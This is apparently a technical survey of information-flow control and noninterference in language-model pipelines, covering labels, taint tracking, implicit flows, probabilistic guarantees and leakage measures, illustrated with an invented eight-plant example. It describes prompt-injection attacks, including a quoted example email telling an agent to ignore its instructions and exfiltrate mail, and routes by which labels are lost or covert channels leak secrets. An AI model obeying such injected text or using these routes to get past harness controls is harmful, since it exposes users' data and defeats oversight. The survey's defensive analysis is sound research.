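# Information-flow control and noninterference in language-model pipelines

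## Labels, taint tracking and pipelines of model calls

Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that deals with where information can travel once a program has it, such as whether anything in a file can reach a second file, an outgoing message, or a person who had no right to open the first. Access control decides only whether the program may open the file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, give the typical policy, that an attacker who watches a program's output cannot infer its secret input, and point out that neither access control nor encryption directly enforces it. Since the 1970s researchers have developed tools for such policies: labels on data, rules for combining labels, and a property called noninterference, which holds when changing a secret changes nothing that a given observer can see. More recently they have begun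 to apply these tools to programs built from language models.

Many of those programs are pipelines, which make several calls to a language model and pass text between them. In a common arrangement, one call, the decomposer, reads a hard question (the root question) and writes easier subquestions. Other calls, the executors, answer one subquestion each, and a final call combines their answers. The harness is the ordinary program code around the model. It assembles each call's context, which is all the text the call receives as input, runs tools such as a database search, and enforces rules. Information from earlier calls reaches a later call only if the harness stores it and puts it in that call's context.

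Reading an executor's context may not be enough to establish what it could have learned about the root question, because a subquestion can hint at the root question without repeating any of its words, and the fact that the harness made the call can also be informative.

### Why designers isolate executors

The simplest reason to hide the root question from an executor is that the question is confidential. Designers may also want to hide executors' answers from each other, since an executor that has read another's answer may simply repeat it, which makes their agreement a weak check. A further reason to hide the root question is that its wording can bias the answer. For example, a user remarks that the answer is probably B, and the model answers B without mentioning the remark in its written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan,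 Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

In their remedy, factored decomposition, the model first acts as a decomposer. It reads the root question and writes a list of subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers of others. The harness puts each subquestion that can stand alone into a fresh context, where the model answers it without seeing the root question or the other subquestions. The harness then returns the answers to the decomposer, which copies, drops or rewrites the remaining subquestions and fills in earlier answers where needed. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has enough information. A last call receives the root question and all the subquestions and answers, and picks a final answer. When the root question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore, one fresh context received only "When was the band The Shins formed?", which does not reveal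 that the root question compares two bands.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on four sets of multiple-choice questions with one model, which shared its base with Claude 1.3. They added to each question a remark from the user favouring a wrong answer. The remark lowered accuracy by 21.3 percentage points with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and by 9.2 with factored decomposition. It lowered accuracy by 29.1 points with an intermediate method, in which the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers but in a single context, with the root question in view. The separate contexts, rather than the splitting into subquestions, therefore seem to have reduced the remark's effect. Without any misleading remark, however, factored decomposition scored 81.8% against 86.0% for step-by-step reasoning, and some executors received subquestions that nobody could answer without more context.

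This is indirect evidence about what the executors could have learned. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected less bias only "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features", and the decomposer that writes the subquestions has read the whole question, including the remark. They also measured the accuracy of the final answer, which a subquestion could leave unharmed even if it revealed the root question completely. Some of the remaining 9.2-point drop may come from the last call, which reads the root question again. The figures are for a 2023 model, and a current one might be swayed more or less by the remark. Several recent security designs for AI agents also give different model calls different contexts, though mostly to protect decisions from hostile text.

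### Confinement

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered an early version of this situation. A customer program hands data to a service program, and the problem is how to stop the service from passing the data to the service's owner. The service could write the data into a file in the owner's directory. Less obviously, it could encode data in the customer's bill, because the owner must receive a copy. Restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures. The service can also signal data by varying how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, because another program can detect the effect on the machine's speed.

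Lampson sorted these routes into storage that both sides can reach, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, he suggested bounding its capacity instead. He started by requiring that a confined program keep no memory between calls. In a 1974 paper on such "memoryless subsystems", Fenton built a model of one and proved it correct.

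In a pipeline, the decomposer corresponds to Lampson's service and holds the confidential root question. The executor corresponds to the service's owner, and the subquestion corresponds to the bill, because the executor receives it through a channel that the designers had to leave open. The harness corresponds to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that handles calls between programs and that the customer has little choice but to trust.

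### Labels and the order between them

Lampson worked from a list of leaks, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set covert channels aside and gave a rule for the rest that a machine can check. Every piece of data carries a label, which she called a security class. A relation between labels, written A → B and read "A may flow to B", states when information labelled A may enter a place labelled B. A result computed from data labelled A and data labelled B takes the label A ⊕ B, the join of the two. If a program computes a value from inputs a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, security requires that

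label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

Denning argued that most of the structure follows from consistency. If A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A must be allowed to flow directly to C, because a program could otherwise get around the restriction by going through B. The join of A and B must be at least as restrictive as each of them, but no more restrictive than that requires, so any place that may receive both A and B may also receive their combination. If the set of labels is finite and includes a lowest label that may flow anywhere, these conditions make it a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

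The smallest useful lattice has two labels, public and secret, and data may flow from public to secret but not back. Denning also described a system holding medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of those categories and data may flow only to places whose label includes every category in the data's own label. The join of two labels is their union. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a lattice in which a label lists the people who may read the data, so the join is the intersection. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

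Taint tracking computes these labels while the program runs, giving each result the join of its inputs' labels. The alternative is to check the program before it runs. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* presents a check simple enough to fit into the analysis phase of most compilers of the time.

Labels can protect the confidentiality of data by recording who may read it. They can also protect integrity by recording who may have influenced the data, under the rule that untrusted data must not affect an action that requires trusted input. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the confidentiality rule to Bell–LaPadula and the integrity rule to Biba, two classic computer security models, and enforce both at once on an AI agent.

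### Flows without copying

Denning separated explicit flows, in which a program copies or computes with the data itself, from implicit flows, in which information passes through the program's choice of action. Her example of an implicit flow is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts at 1, it becomes 0 when a is 0 and stays at 1 otherwise, so anyone who later reads b can tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran.

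The obvious repair is to add the label of a condition to every variable that the program assigns under that condition. Fenton found a short program that defeats it, which Denning reproduces. Here a is secret, and b and c start out public:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If a is true, the second line does nothing, so c stays false and public. The third line then tests only a public variable and sets b to true, so b stays public too. If a is false, the second line sets c to true and marks it secret, the third line does nothing, and b remains false and public. Either way, b ends up equal to a but is labelled public, because the tracker doesn't account for the information revealed when the assignment to c is skipped. Denning solved this by having the compiler insert an instruction that raises the label of c whether or not the assignment runs.

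A harness contains many such conditionals. They determine which executors it calls, whether it retries and when it stops, and each can depend on secret data.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) states the goal without reference to any mechanism. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer developed the idea, credits it with giving military multilevel security policies a formal footing. They insisted on separating the policy, which is a requirement, from the system, which may or may not satisfy it. Taint tracking is one way of trying to meet the requirement, and a tracker fails on Fenton's program. For a pipeline, the requirement is that changing the secret part of the root question, with everything else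 held fixed, leaves the executor's view unchanged.

They also noted that their approach does not cover breaches in which someone infers unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have. This exclusion matters when the observer is a language model, because an executor may be able to guess what its caller is looking for from the records it legitimately holds and general knowledge from its training, without any forbidden flow.

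### Prompt injection, and who the observer is

Most work that applies these ideas to language models started from a different worry, prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input to make it depart from its intended task. Girrens and Wang trace the problem to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, natural language. In direct injection the attacker submits the text to the model, and in indirect injection the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a file. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails, one of which tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. An attack cannot be identified by its wording alone, because agents often need to follow instructions they come across, such as those in a tool's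 documentation. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that an attack differs from a useful adjustment in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

An integrity label records where a piece of text came from, which is why integrity dominates this literature. Christodorescu and colleagues also explain why enforcement should sit outside the model. Training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and an attacker can look for the cases where it fails, whereas a rule in the harness can hold every time. By the same reasoning, never showing a secret to a decomposer is a stronger safeguard than asking the decomposer not to mention it.

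These systems also protect confidentiality, but against a different observer. Costa and colleagues assume that the adversary sees only the effects of certain tool calls, not the queries to the model or its responses. Under that assumption, a model that has read a secret leaks nothing until the agent acts. When the executor is the observer, the secret leaks as soon as it enters the executor's context, even if the executor never uses it. Costa and colleagues also treat the user's message as public, whereas here it contains the secret. A system could therefore block every prompt injection and still put the user's entire request into each executor's context.

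### Eight plants

In an invented example, a manufacturer with eight plants asks a pipeline whether to close a particular one. The root question names the plant, and the plant's identity is the secret. The decomposer and the combining call may read the root question, but the executors may not. There are eight executors, and each holds the records of one plant. The records contain no clue to which plant is named, and to the executors all eight are equally likely beforehand, so the secret amounts to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

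In design A, the harness sends all eight executors the same question, "Summarise this plant's output, costs and orders for the last three years", which a programmer wrote in advance. The combining call reads the root question and uses the answers it needs. If the company had asked about a different plant, every executor would have received the same context. The company pays for eight calls when one might have been enough.

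Design B avoids the other seven calls by sending the same fixed question only to the executor that holds the records of the plant in question. The text is as harmless as before, but an executor that knows how the pipeline works can infer from receiving any question that its own plant is the one being asked about. This is an implicit flow, and a check that inspects only the wording of subquestions will miss it.

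Design C calls all eight executors again but lets the decomposer, which has read the root question, word each subquestion as it likes. This is closest to factored decomposition, and it probably gets the most useful answers, because the decomposer can ask about whatever the decision depends on. It might ask the fifth plant about severance pay and the terms of its lease, and ask the other seven about output. Or it might write eight bland questions that reveal nothing. Taint tracking treats both cases the same. The decomposer wrote all the subquestions after reading the root question, so they all inherit its label, and a strict harness would refuse to send any of them. If the harness sends them anyway, what an executor could learn depends on the wording. The fifth executor can guess a good deal from a question about severance pay. The others may also learn something if they can work out what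 they would have been asked had their own plant been the one in question.

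## Stating what an executor could have learned

A checkable claim about what an executor could have learned must specify the secret, the observer, everything the observer sees, and whatever stays the same while the secret varies. Nobody can check a claim that says only that the fifth executor in the eight-plant pipeline did not know the root question. The root question contains several facts, of which the company may care about only one, and two runs can produce different contexts for reasons unrelated to any of them.

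### The parts of the claim

The secret is a variable with a set of possible values. If the secret is the plant's name, it has eight possible values. Design A hides it by sending every executor the same question, which a programmer wrote in advance. A designer could choose a wider secret, such as what the company asked. The possible values would then include questions about a new supplier or a pay deal, for which the harness would presumably send other text or make no calls. An executor that reads "Summarise this plant's output, costs and orders for the last three years" can tell that the company's question is about how plants are performing, so design A does not hide the general subject.

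The observer may be one executor or several together. Suppose the harness draws a random number from 1 to 8 and gives it to the first executor as a reference number. It adds the same number to the number of the plant under review, subtracts 8 if the sum exceeds 8, and gives the result to the second executor. Each executor sees a number that is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8, whichever plant the company named. Anyone who sees both can subtract the first from the second, add 8 if the result is below 1, and get the plant's number. If the two executors share a file, or a later call that must not know the plant reads both contexts, the claim has to cover what the two contexts reveal together.

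The observer's view is what it sees. For a model call without tools or memory, this is the context, including any date, file name or run number that the harness inserts. Tools enlarge the view because a search result may depend on what another call did earlier. The view also has to cover the case in which the harness makes no call, which is where design B leaks.

Everything else stays fixed: the plants' records, the harness code, the programmer's text and the model. If one plant's records include a memo about its possible closure, the comparison changes the plant in the root question but leaves the memo where it was. This mismatch is deliberate, because the aim is to isolate what the pipeline passes on, but it means the claim does not cover anything that could be inferred from the memo.

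### Deterministic noninterference

Write s for the secret, x for everything that stays fixed, and V(s, x) for the executor's view. Deterministic noninterference requires that

V(s, x) = V(s′, x) for all s, s′ and x.

For an executor, this means that its context is identical, character for character, whatever the secret is. Design A passes, but it would fail if the harness shortened long records by keeping the passages most relevant to the root question. One pair of differing contexts refutes the property, but no number of matching pairs proves it while an untested pair could still differ.

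The equation is hard to apply to text that a model writes, because the contexts can differ between runs even when nothing has leaked. For example, suppose the common question for all eight executors is written by a model call that has never seen the plant's name. The call might write "Summarise this plant's output" in one run and "Give an overview of production" in the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

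One repair is to count the random draws as part of x, so that the property compares two runs with the same draws. This is stricter than necessary. In the reference-number example, naming a different plant changes the second executor's number for any fixed draw, so the repaired property fails even though that executor cannot learn anything from its number alone.

### Probabilistic noninterference

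Probabilistic noninterference compares how likely each view is:

Pr(V = v | s, x) = Pr(V = v | s′, x) for all s, s′, x and every view v.

The executor may receive different contexts in different runs, as long as each context is exactly as likely under one secret as under another. The second executor's number and a common question written without knowledge of the plant both meet this condition. Design A meets it trivially, because each executor's context is the same in every run.

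In Design C, a decomposer that has read the root question writes every subquestion. The design fails if the decomposer is even slightly more likely to ask the fifth executor about severance pay when the fifth plant is the one under review. Reading the subquestion it wrote is not enough to determine whether the design fails, because the property also concerns the subquestions it might have written.

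The equality also covers runs that stop before the executor receives anything. If the harness stops 2% of runs under one secret and 4% under another, the property fails even if the contexts of the other runs look harmless. A harness that enforces labels has to stop some runs, and whether it stops a given run can depend on the secret.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define a weaker property that tolerates such stops. They prove that it holds for every program in LLMbda, a small language they designed to describe agents.

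LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which programs consist of functions applied to arguments, with a conversation, which is a list of messages. A program can append a prompt to the conversation, sample a response from the model based on all its messages, work on a temporary copy of it, or empty it. Every value carries a label. The conversation carries a single label, the join of the labels of everything the program has sent, and a response inherits it. If the program runs a response as code, the results inherit that label too.

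Another label, the program-counter label, records which data influenced the decision to carry out the current step. If a test on a secret leads the program to add a prompt to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run. If it only raised the conversation's label, the secret could still leak when the program skipped that step, as it does through a skipped assignment in Fenton's program.

Garby and colleagues state their property for an observer at a level m, who can read exactly those values whose labels may flow to m. Two expressions are m-indistinguishable, written e₀ ~ₘ e₁, if they match everywhere except inside parts that this observer cannot read. Inside those parts anything may differ, even the label. Two conversations are m-indistinguishable if they are identical or if the observer can read neither. For example, these two records look the same to an executor that may read only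 public data:

```
{task: "review", plant: secret:3}
{task: "review", plant: secret:5}
```

If the programmer had forgotten to mark the plant's number as secret, the records would count as different, and the theorem would not limit what an executor could learn from the difference.

### Compatible outcomes

Because the model samples its responses, the same starting point can lead to different final results, each with a probability. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. The difference is the probability that the run never reaches a result, because it loops forever or a label check stops it. Results that look the same at level m count as one, with their probabilities added.

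Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the results q from two m-indistinguishable starting points. Probabilistic noninterference requires μ = ν. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI, requires only that μ and ν be compatible, which means that some ω exists with

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Informally, two outcomes are compatible if they could become equal if more runs finished. Garby and colleagues first required equal probabilities among the runs that do finish, but found that this definition was wrong. A small example suggests why. The model answers X or Y with equal probability. Every run finishes under plant 5, but under plant 3 a label check stops each run that answers Y. Among finished runs, X therefore has probability 50% under plant 5 and 100% under plant 3. The rejected definition would count this as a violation, although the only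 difference is that some runs stopped. The outcomes are compatible because an ω that gives 50% to each answer covers both.

The definition of TIPNI comes from a general method by Hunt, Sands and Stucki for weakening security properties so that they ignore termination. Smith and Alpízar turned out to have already proposed essentially the same property for a simpler kind of program. TIPNI reduces to more familiar properties in two special cases. If every run finishes, compatible outcomes must be equal, so TIPNI becomes probabilistic noninterference. If the model is deterministic, TIPNI means that whenever both runs finish, their results look the same to the observer.

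Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program, including one that runs code the model has written, satisfies TIPNI at every level m (Theorem 1). Their proof uses a second way of running programs, which skips any part of the computation as soon as its label becomes one the observer cannot read and replaces the result with an empty record. They also checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

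Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, because the skipped parts could only have changed things the observer cannot see or kept the run from finishing. It also gives the same probabilities for any two indistinguishable starting points, because it discards the parts in which they differ. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so they can serve as the ω for both starting points.

### How much unfinished runs can reveal

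Lemma 5 limits the difference that TIPNI leaves open. Write div(μ) for the probability that a run never finishes, and Δ for the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

The bound follows quickly from the definition. For each q, ω(q) must be at least the larger of μ(q) and ν(q), which equals half of μ(q) + ν(q) + |μ(q) − ν(q)|. Adding up over all q gives

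½ [(1 − div(μ)) + (1 − div(ν)) + 2Δ] ≤ 1,

and rearranging gives the lemma.

Suppose that 2% of runs never finish when the company names plant 3, and 4% never finish when it names plant 5. The distance is then at most 3%. It can reach that figure. Say the executor receives either context X or context Y:

| Outcome | Plant 3 | Plant 5 | ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context X | 52% | 48% | 52% |
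| Context Y | 46% | 48% | 48% |
| Run never finishes | 2% | 4% | 0% |

The probabilities of the two contexts differ by 4 and 2 percentage points, so the distance is half their sum, or 3%. If an observer can also tell when a run fails to finish, failure counts as a third outcome and adds another 2 points to the sum, which raises the distance to 4%. If plants 3 and 5 were the only candidates and equally likely, that observer could raise its chance of naming the right one from 50% to at most 52%.

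The bound is only useful when few runs fail. If label checks stop 30% of runs under either secret, the lemma allows a distance of 30%. The bound is also an average, and an individual context can reveal far more. A context might appear in 2% of runs under plant 5 and never under plant 3, because under plant 3 a check stops the corresponding runs. TIPNI permits this, but an executor that receives the context can rule out plant 3. The bound also applies only to a single run, so a harness that retries after every failure gives the observer more chances to tell the secrets apart.

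### From a program's result to an executor's context

Theorem 1 concerns a program's return value and final conversation, whereas an executor's context exists in the middle of a run. An LLMbda program can send a secret to a model in a temporary conversation, discard the conversation and still satisfy the theorem, as long as the observer can read nothing derived from the response. The theorem therefore suits claims about what an outsider could learn from the program's output, but not claims about what the model that received the prompt could have learned.

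Theorem 1 can still support a claim about an executor if one cuts the program just before the executor's call and treats the finished context as the result. The context must carry a label that the executor may read, and a programmer can enforce this with an assertion that stops the run if it doesn't. The theorem then limits how the context can vary with the secret.

In design A, the question and the records carry such labels, and the plant's name doesn't affect anything before the calls. If every run reaches the calls, TIPNI gives exact equality. If network faults crash 1% of runs before the calls, Lemma 5 alone bounds the distance at 1%, although the true distance is zero if the faults are independent of the plant.

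All this assumes that the model's response depends only on the conversation and chance. Garby and colleagues represent the model as a fixed probability for each response given the messages so far. A hosted model that remembers earlier conversations with the same customer would violate this assumption, and it could carry the plant's name from the decomposer's call to an executor's call without the name passing through the harness.

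### Explicit secrecy

FIDES, the agent planner that Costa and colleagues built, has a weaker guarantee for confidential data. In its formal model the agent's tools share a datastore, and each variable in it is either low (public) or high (secret). The adversary sees every assignment to a low variable. Two datastores d₁ and d₂ are low-equivalent, written d₁ =ʟ d₂, if all their low variables agree. A run that starts from d₁ makes a certain series of tool calls, and g is the function that describes their combined effect on a datastore. Explicit secrecy requires that

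g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =ʟ d₂.

One could test whether secrets affect the public variables by recording the tool calls from a run and replaying them on a datastore with different secrets. The public variables must come out the same. This does not check whether the agent would have made the same calls if it had started with the other secrets, so information can still leak through its choice of calls.

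Costa and colleagues settled for this because they considered noninterference too restrictive. They argued that once an agent had called a tool that may read secrets, noninterference would essentially rule out any later call to a tool that may write to a public variable. For this analysis, they also assumed that the model is a deterministic function of its input. This keeps probabilities out of the definition, but it is not true of a model that samples its words.

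One can apply explicit secrecy to an executor by treating the executor's context as a low variable. Design A passes. Design B, which sends a fixed question only to the plant under review, also passes, because the replay repeats everything, including the choice of recipient.

On a literal reading, even design C satisfies explicit secrecy. The function g keeps the arguments of each tool call unchanged from the recorded run, so a subquestion that the decomposer wrote after reading the plant's name reappears word for word in the replay. FIDES could still refuse to send that subquestion, because the subquestion inherits the root question's label. The labels are therefore a better safeguard here than explicit secrecy, which alone guarantees very little about what an executor could learn.

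Garby and colleagues also credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one agent loop with variable tools and a fixed control structure. They note that FIDES does not track secrets through data-dependent control flow, so the theorem presumably concerns integrity, meaning what untrusted text can influence. If so, it does not directly address what an executor learns.

### Learning and guessing

An executor may guess the secret correctly even when noninterference holds. Suppose the fifth plant's records show three years of losses and a lease that is about to run out. From those records and general knowledge of business, a capable model might put the chance that its plant is the one under review at 60%. Under design A it will still put the chance at 60% after reading the question. Bayes' rule shows why:

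Pr(s | v, x) = Pr(v | s, x) · Pr(s | x) / Pr(v | x).

Under probabilistic noninterference, Pr(v | s, x) is the same for every secret and therefore equals Pr(v | x). By Bayes' rule, Pr(s | v, x) = Pr(s | x), so even an observer who already knew all the records would learn nothing about the secret from the executor's context. A test that only asks an executor to name the plant cannot distinguish a leak from a good guess, unless someone also measures how well the executor guesses when the pipeline gives it no information about the plant.

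Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Gradual Release* (2007), define security in terms of what an observer knows. In the notation used here, the observer's knowledge is the set of secrets that could have produced its view:

K(v) = { s′ : V(s′, x) = v }.

Deterministic noninterference holds if this set always contains every possible secret. Costa and colleagues give an equivalent definition of explicit secrecy in the same style, which requires that the replayed tool calls not let the adversary rule out any starting datastore it could not already rule out.

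Sets of possibilities are too coarse to describe what an executor learns when the decomposer words its subquestions partly at random. Suppose that in design C the decomposer asks the fifth executor about severance pay in 90% of runs when the fifth plant is under review, and in 1% of runs when another plant is under review. If the records give no clues, each plant starts with a 12.5% probability of being the one under review. An executor that receives the severance question cannot exclude any plant, so its set of possibilities stays the same, but by Bayes' rule the probability of the fifth plant rises to about 93%. Halpern and O'Neill's *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (2008) includes probabilistic definitions of secrecy that cover such cases.

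### Claims that allow a little leakage

Design C might be acceptable to a company that can tolerate some learning, if it knew how much. Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), proposed comparing the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after it sees its view. The result, called min-entropy leakage, is

leakage = log₂ [ Σᵥ maxₛ Pr(s) · Pr(v | s) / maxₛ Pr(s) ].

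The denominator is the chance that an observer's best guess is correct before seeing a view. The numerator is the average chance that their best guess is correct after seeing one. One bit of leakage means the chance has doubled.

In the severance example, the fifth executor starts with a 1/8 chance of guessing correctly, or 12.5%. After seeing its view, it has a chance of (0.90 + 0.99)/8, or about 23.6%. The ratio is 1.89, so the leakage is log₂ 1.89, or about 0.92 bits out of a possible 3. Under design A, the executor has only one possible view, so the ratio is 1 and the leakage is zero.

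Smith preferred min-entropy leakage to the more familiar measure based on Shannon entropy, which can make a dangerous program look safe. Suppose a secret number consists of 64 random bits. One program publishes the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise publishes 1. Another always publishes the secret's last nine bits. The first program reveals the whole secret in one run out of eight, while the second leaves an observer with only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing it. Yet the first seems slightly safer by Shannon's measure, which puts its leakage at about 8.2 bits and the second's at 9. Min-entropy leakage is 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

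A leakage figure depends on the probabilities the observer assigned to the secrets beforehand. If an executor assigned 90% probability to one plant and its context lowers that to 60%, that plant is still its best guess. If the same plant remains the best guess for every context the executor might receive, the formula gives zero leakage even though the probabilities have changed. When all secrets are equally likely beforehand, leakage is zero only if no context changes the probabilities, so zero leakage is equivalent to probabilistic noninterference.

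If an executor can have at most n different views for a given x, the leakage is at most log₂ n bits, whatever the observer believed. But a leakage figure, like the bound in Lemma 5, is an average over runs, so the 0.92 bits in the severance example includes the runs in which the executor becomes 93% sure.

### A complete claim

A designer can make the strongest of these claims for design A. Changing which of the eight plants the company names, while keeping the records, the harness code and the programmer's question the same, does not change any executor's context. This holds even for an observer who reads all eight contexts together. It assumes that the executors have no tools and no memory of other calls, and that the harness builds their contexts without using the root question.

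Other designs may have to settle for one of the weaker options in this general form:

> [The observer] sees [everything in the view, including whether a call takes place]. If [the assumptions about the model, the harness and the labels] hold and [the fixed items] stay the same, then for any two values of [the secret] in [the set of possible values], [the observer] receives [identical contexts / each context with the same probability / contexts whose distributions differ by a statistical distance of at most d, because some runs do not finish / contexts that leak at most b bits, given stated prior beliefs].

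## Assigning labels and carrying them through a model call

A claim of this form depends on the labels being right. Before the first call, someone has to label the root question, the records and the programmer's text, which requires judging who may read what. After that, the harness has to label everything the models write. Unlike the code of an ordinary program, a model call doesn't show which inputs went into the result.

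### Choosing the labels

With two labels, public and secret, a programmer can hide the root question from the executors by marking it secret and letting them read only public data. But two labels are not enough to limit each executor to its own plant's records. If the records of plants 3 and 5 were both public, executor 3 could read both, and if both were secret, it could read neither.

A label that lists permitted readers solves this, and the join of two such labels is their intersection. For integrity, Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who may have written the data. The join of these labels is their union, because anyone who could have influenced either piece of data could have influenced the combination. If a supplier wrote one page of a plant's records and the plant's accountant wrote the rest, either could have shaped a summary of them.

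Writers' labels normally help a system decide whether to trust a result, but they also help show what an executor could have learned. If a designer treats the root question as a source, and a tracker correctly leaves it off the label of an executor's context, then nothing in that context was copied or computed from the question. Trackers built against prompt injection follow text from a source to an action, so in principle they can follow the root question to an executor.

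Labels can also cover larger or smaller pieces of data. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' planner, a tool returns structured data and can label any part of it. The label applies to everything nested inside that part, so a whole result can share one label or each field can have its own. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an email whose subject and body are untrusted because anyone can write an instruction there, while the sender's address may count as trusted because it has to fit a strict format. Free text has no such divisions, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests dividing it at the boundaries between messages or, for an agent that browses the web, by the site each passage came from.

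Suppose the company fills in a form with one field for the plant and another for the period. The harness can let everyone read the period and copy it into the executors' question. If the company instead types a sentence that mentions both, the whole sentence takes the stricter label unless someone splits it. Labeling each field separately also creates more chances to assign a wrong label. For example, if the company always asks for five years of figures about leased plants and three years about the others, the period reveals whether the plant is leased.

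### Labels for the eight plants

Let the manager who asked the root question be one of the readers, along with the decomposer, the combining call and the eight executors. The labels for plant 5 could then look like this, and the other plants' would follow the same pattern:

| Data | Who may read it |
| --- | --- |
| Root question | manager, decomposer, combining call |
| Question the programmer wrote in advance | everyone |
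| Records of plant 5 | manager, combining call, executor 5 |
| Executor 5's context and answer in design A | manager, combining call, executor 5 |
| Subquestion the decomposer wrote | manager, decomposer, combining call |
| Final answer | manager, combining call |

The programmer chooses the first three labels and the harness computes the rest. Executor 5's context in design A contains the programmer's question and the records of plant 5, so only those who may read both may read the context. Each executor therefore has its own position in the lattice, and none may read another's records or answer. The final answer draws on the root question and all eight answers, so only the manager and the combining call may read it.

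Factored decomposition requires the decomposer to read the executors' answers, so the programmer would add the decomposer to the readers of every plant's records. The executors still could not read the decomposer's later subquestions, because the root question's label excludes all eight of them.

### Who assigns the labels, and how errors show

Zhong and colleagues assume that developers will supply the labels and the policy, which they concede will probably be a burden. A common shortcut is to label data by its source. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) treats tool descriptions and configuration as trusted, and outside information as untrusted unless a specific party vouches for it. In the banking examples of Garby and colleagues, an account number also serves as a label.

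Labelling by source can give a secret the wrong label when it comes from the user. FIDES labels the user's message public by default, so the programmer has to override that label. Otherwise, the decomposer could pass the plant's name to any executor.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses a model instead of a person to label documents. The model reads each document once and assigns a label from a vocabulary of seven sensitivity tiers and six roles. A deterministic gate then uses the label to permit or deny requests. In the experiment, seven model configurations labelled every document five times, giving 3,675 labels and 88,200 gate decisions. Because the gate is deterministic, any disagreement between the five repetitions comes from the model. But repetition cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, so someone still has to compare the labels with correct ones.

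*APPA* (2026) lets an agent use tools that have no labels and label their results later, through an operation called a cast. A ceiling declared in advance limits which labels a cast may assign. *APPA*'s guarantee assumes that each cast assigns a label at least as restrictive as the one a complete set of annotations would have given.

When a label is too strict, the harness refuses something useful and somebody complains. A label that is too loose is much harder to notice because the run goes through as usual. Zhong and colleagues found one such case in their own tests, where text labelled trusted because the user had written it contained a possible prompt injection that their system did not track. Their system also treats unlabelled text as public and trusted, so a forgotten label produces no warning. For the root question, treating unlabelled text as secret would be safer.

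A tool can also lose a label that the programmer assigned correctly. Zhong and colleagues describe one messaging tool that is allowed to send private data and another that returns sent messages labeled as public. An agent can therefore make private data public by sending it to itself in a message. A pipeline would have the same problem if its decomposer saved notes in a shared folder and the executors' search tool returned the folder's contents without their labels.

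### The join rule for model calls

Any part of a model's context may affect any word it writes. Unless a tracker knows better, it must therefore give the output the join of all the input labels. Costa and colleagues first apply this rule to a basic planner, before adding the refinements that make up FIDES. Algorithm 5 is the basic planner, which keeps the conversation and decides what to do next. Algorithm 4 is the loop around it, which queries the model, checks the policy and runs tools. With the root question labelled as in the table, design C, in which the decomposer words each subquestion itself, would run as follows:

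1. The root question arrives with its label, R. Algorithm 5 adds it to the conversation and joins R with the conversation's existing label. Everyone may read what was there before, so the result is R.
2. Algorithm 5 requests a model query. It labels the conversation R and the list of tools public.
3. Algorithm 4 queries the model and gives the response the join of those two labels. This is R again, whatever the response says.
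4. Suppose the model responds by asking to call a tool that sends executor 5 the question "What severance pay would this plant owe?" Algorithm 5 labels the name of the tool R, and each of the arguments too.
5. Algorithm 4 checks the policy, which allows an argument to leave only if every recipient may read it. R does not include executor 5, so the run stops.

If the policy had allowed the call, Algorithm 4 would have joined the labels on the tool's name, its arguments and every stored variable the tool may read, then applied the resulting label to the tool's result and every variable the tool may write. The label on the tool's name records that the root question influenced the decision to make the call. Costa and colleagues' example confidentiality policy checks only the arguments, so it would not stop a call that leaks information only by being made.

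Every subquestion in design C is labelled R, so it must be declassified, or deliberately relabelled so that more observers can read it, before any executor may receive it. This applies even to "Summarise this plant's output", which could go to every executor without declassification if the programmer had written it instead of the decomposer. Passing the subquestion through another model call that has never seen the root question doesn't remove the label, because the call's input is labelled R and its output inherits that label.

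Some systems go further than labelling what the model writes. *ACE* (2025) starts every variable with the label of the user's query, on the reasoning that sensitive information in the query may have contaminated it. Girrens and Wang compute the label of a step s in a plan from the variables x₁, …, xₙ that it uses:

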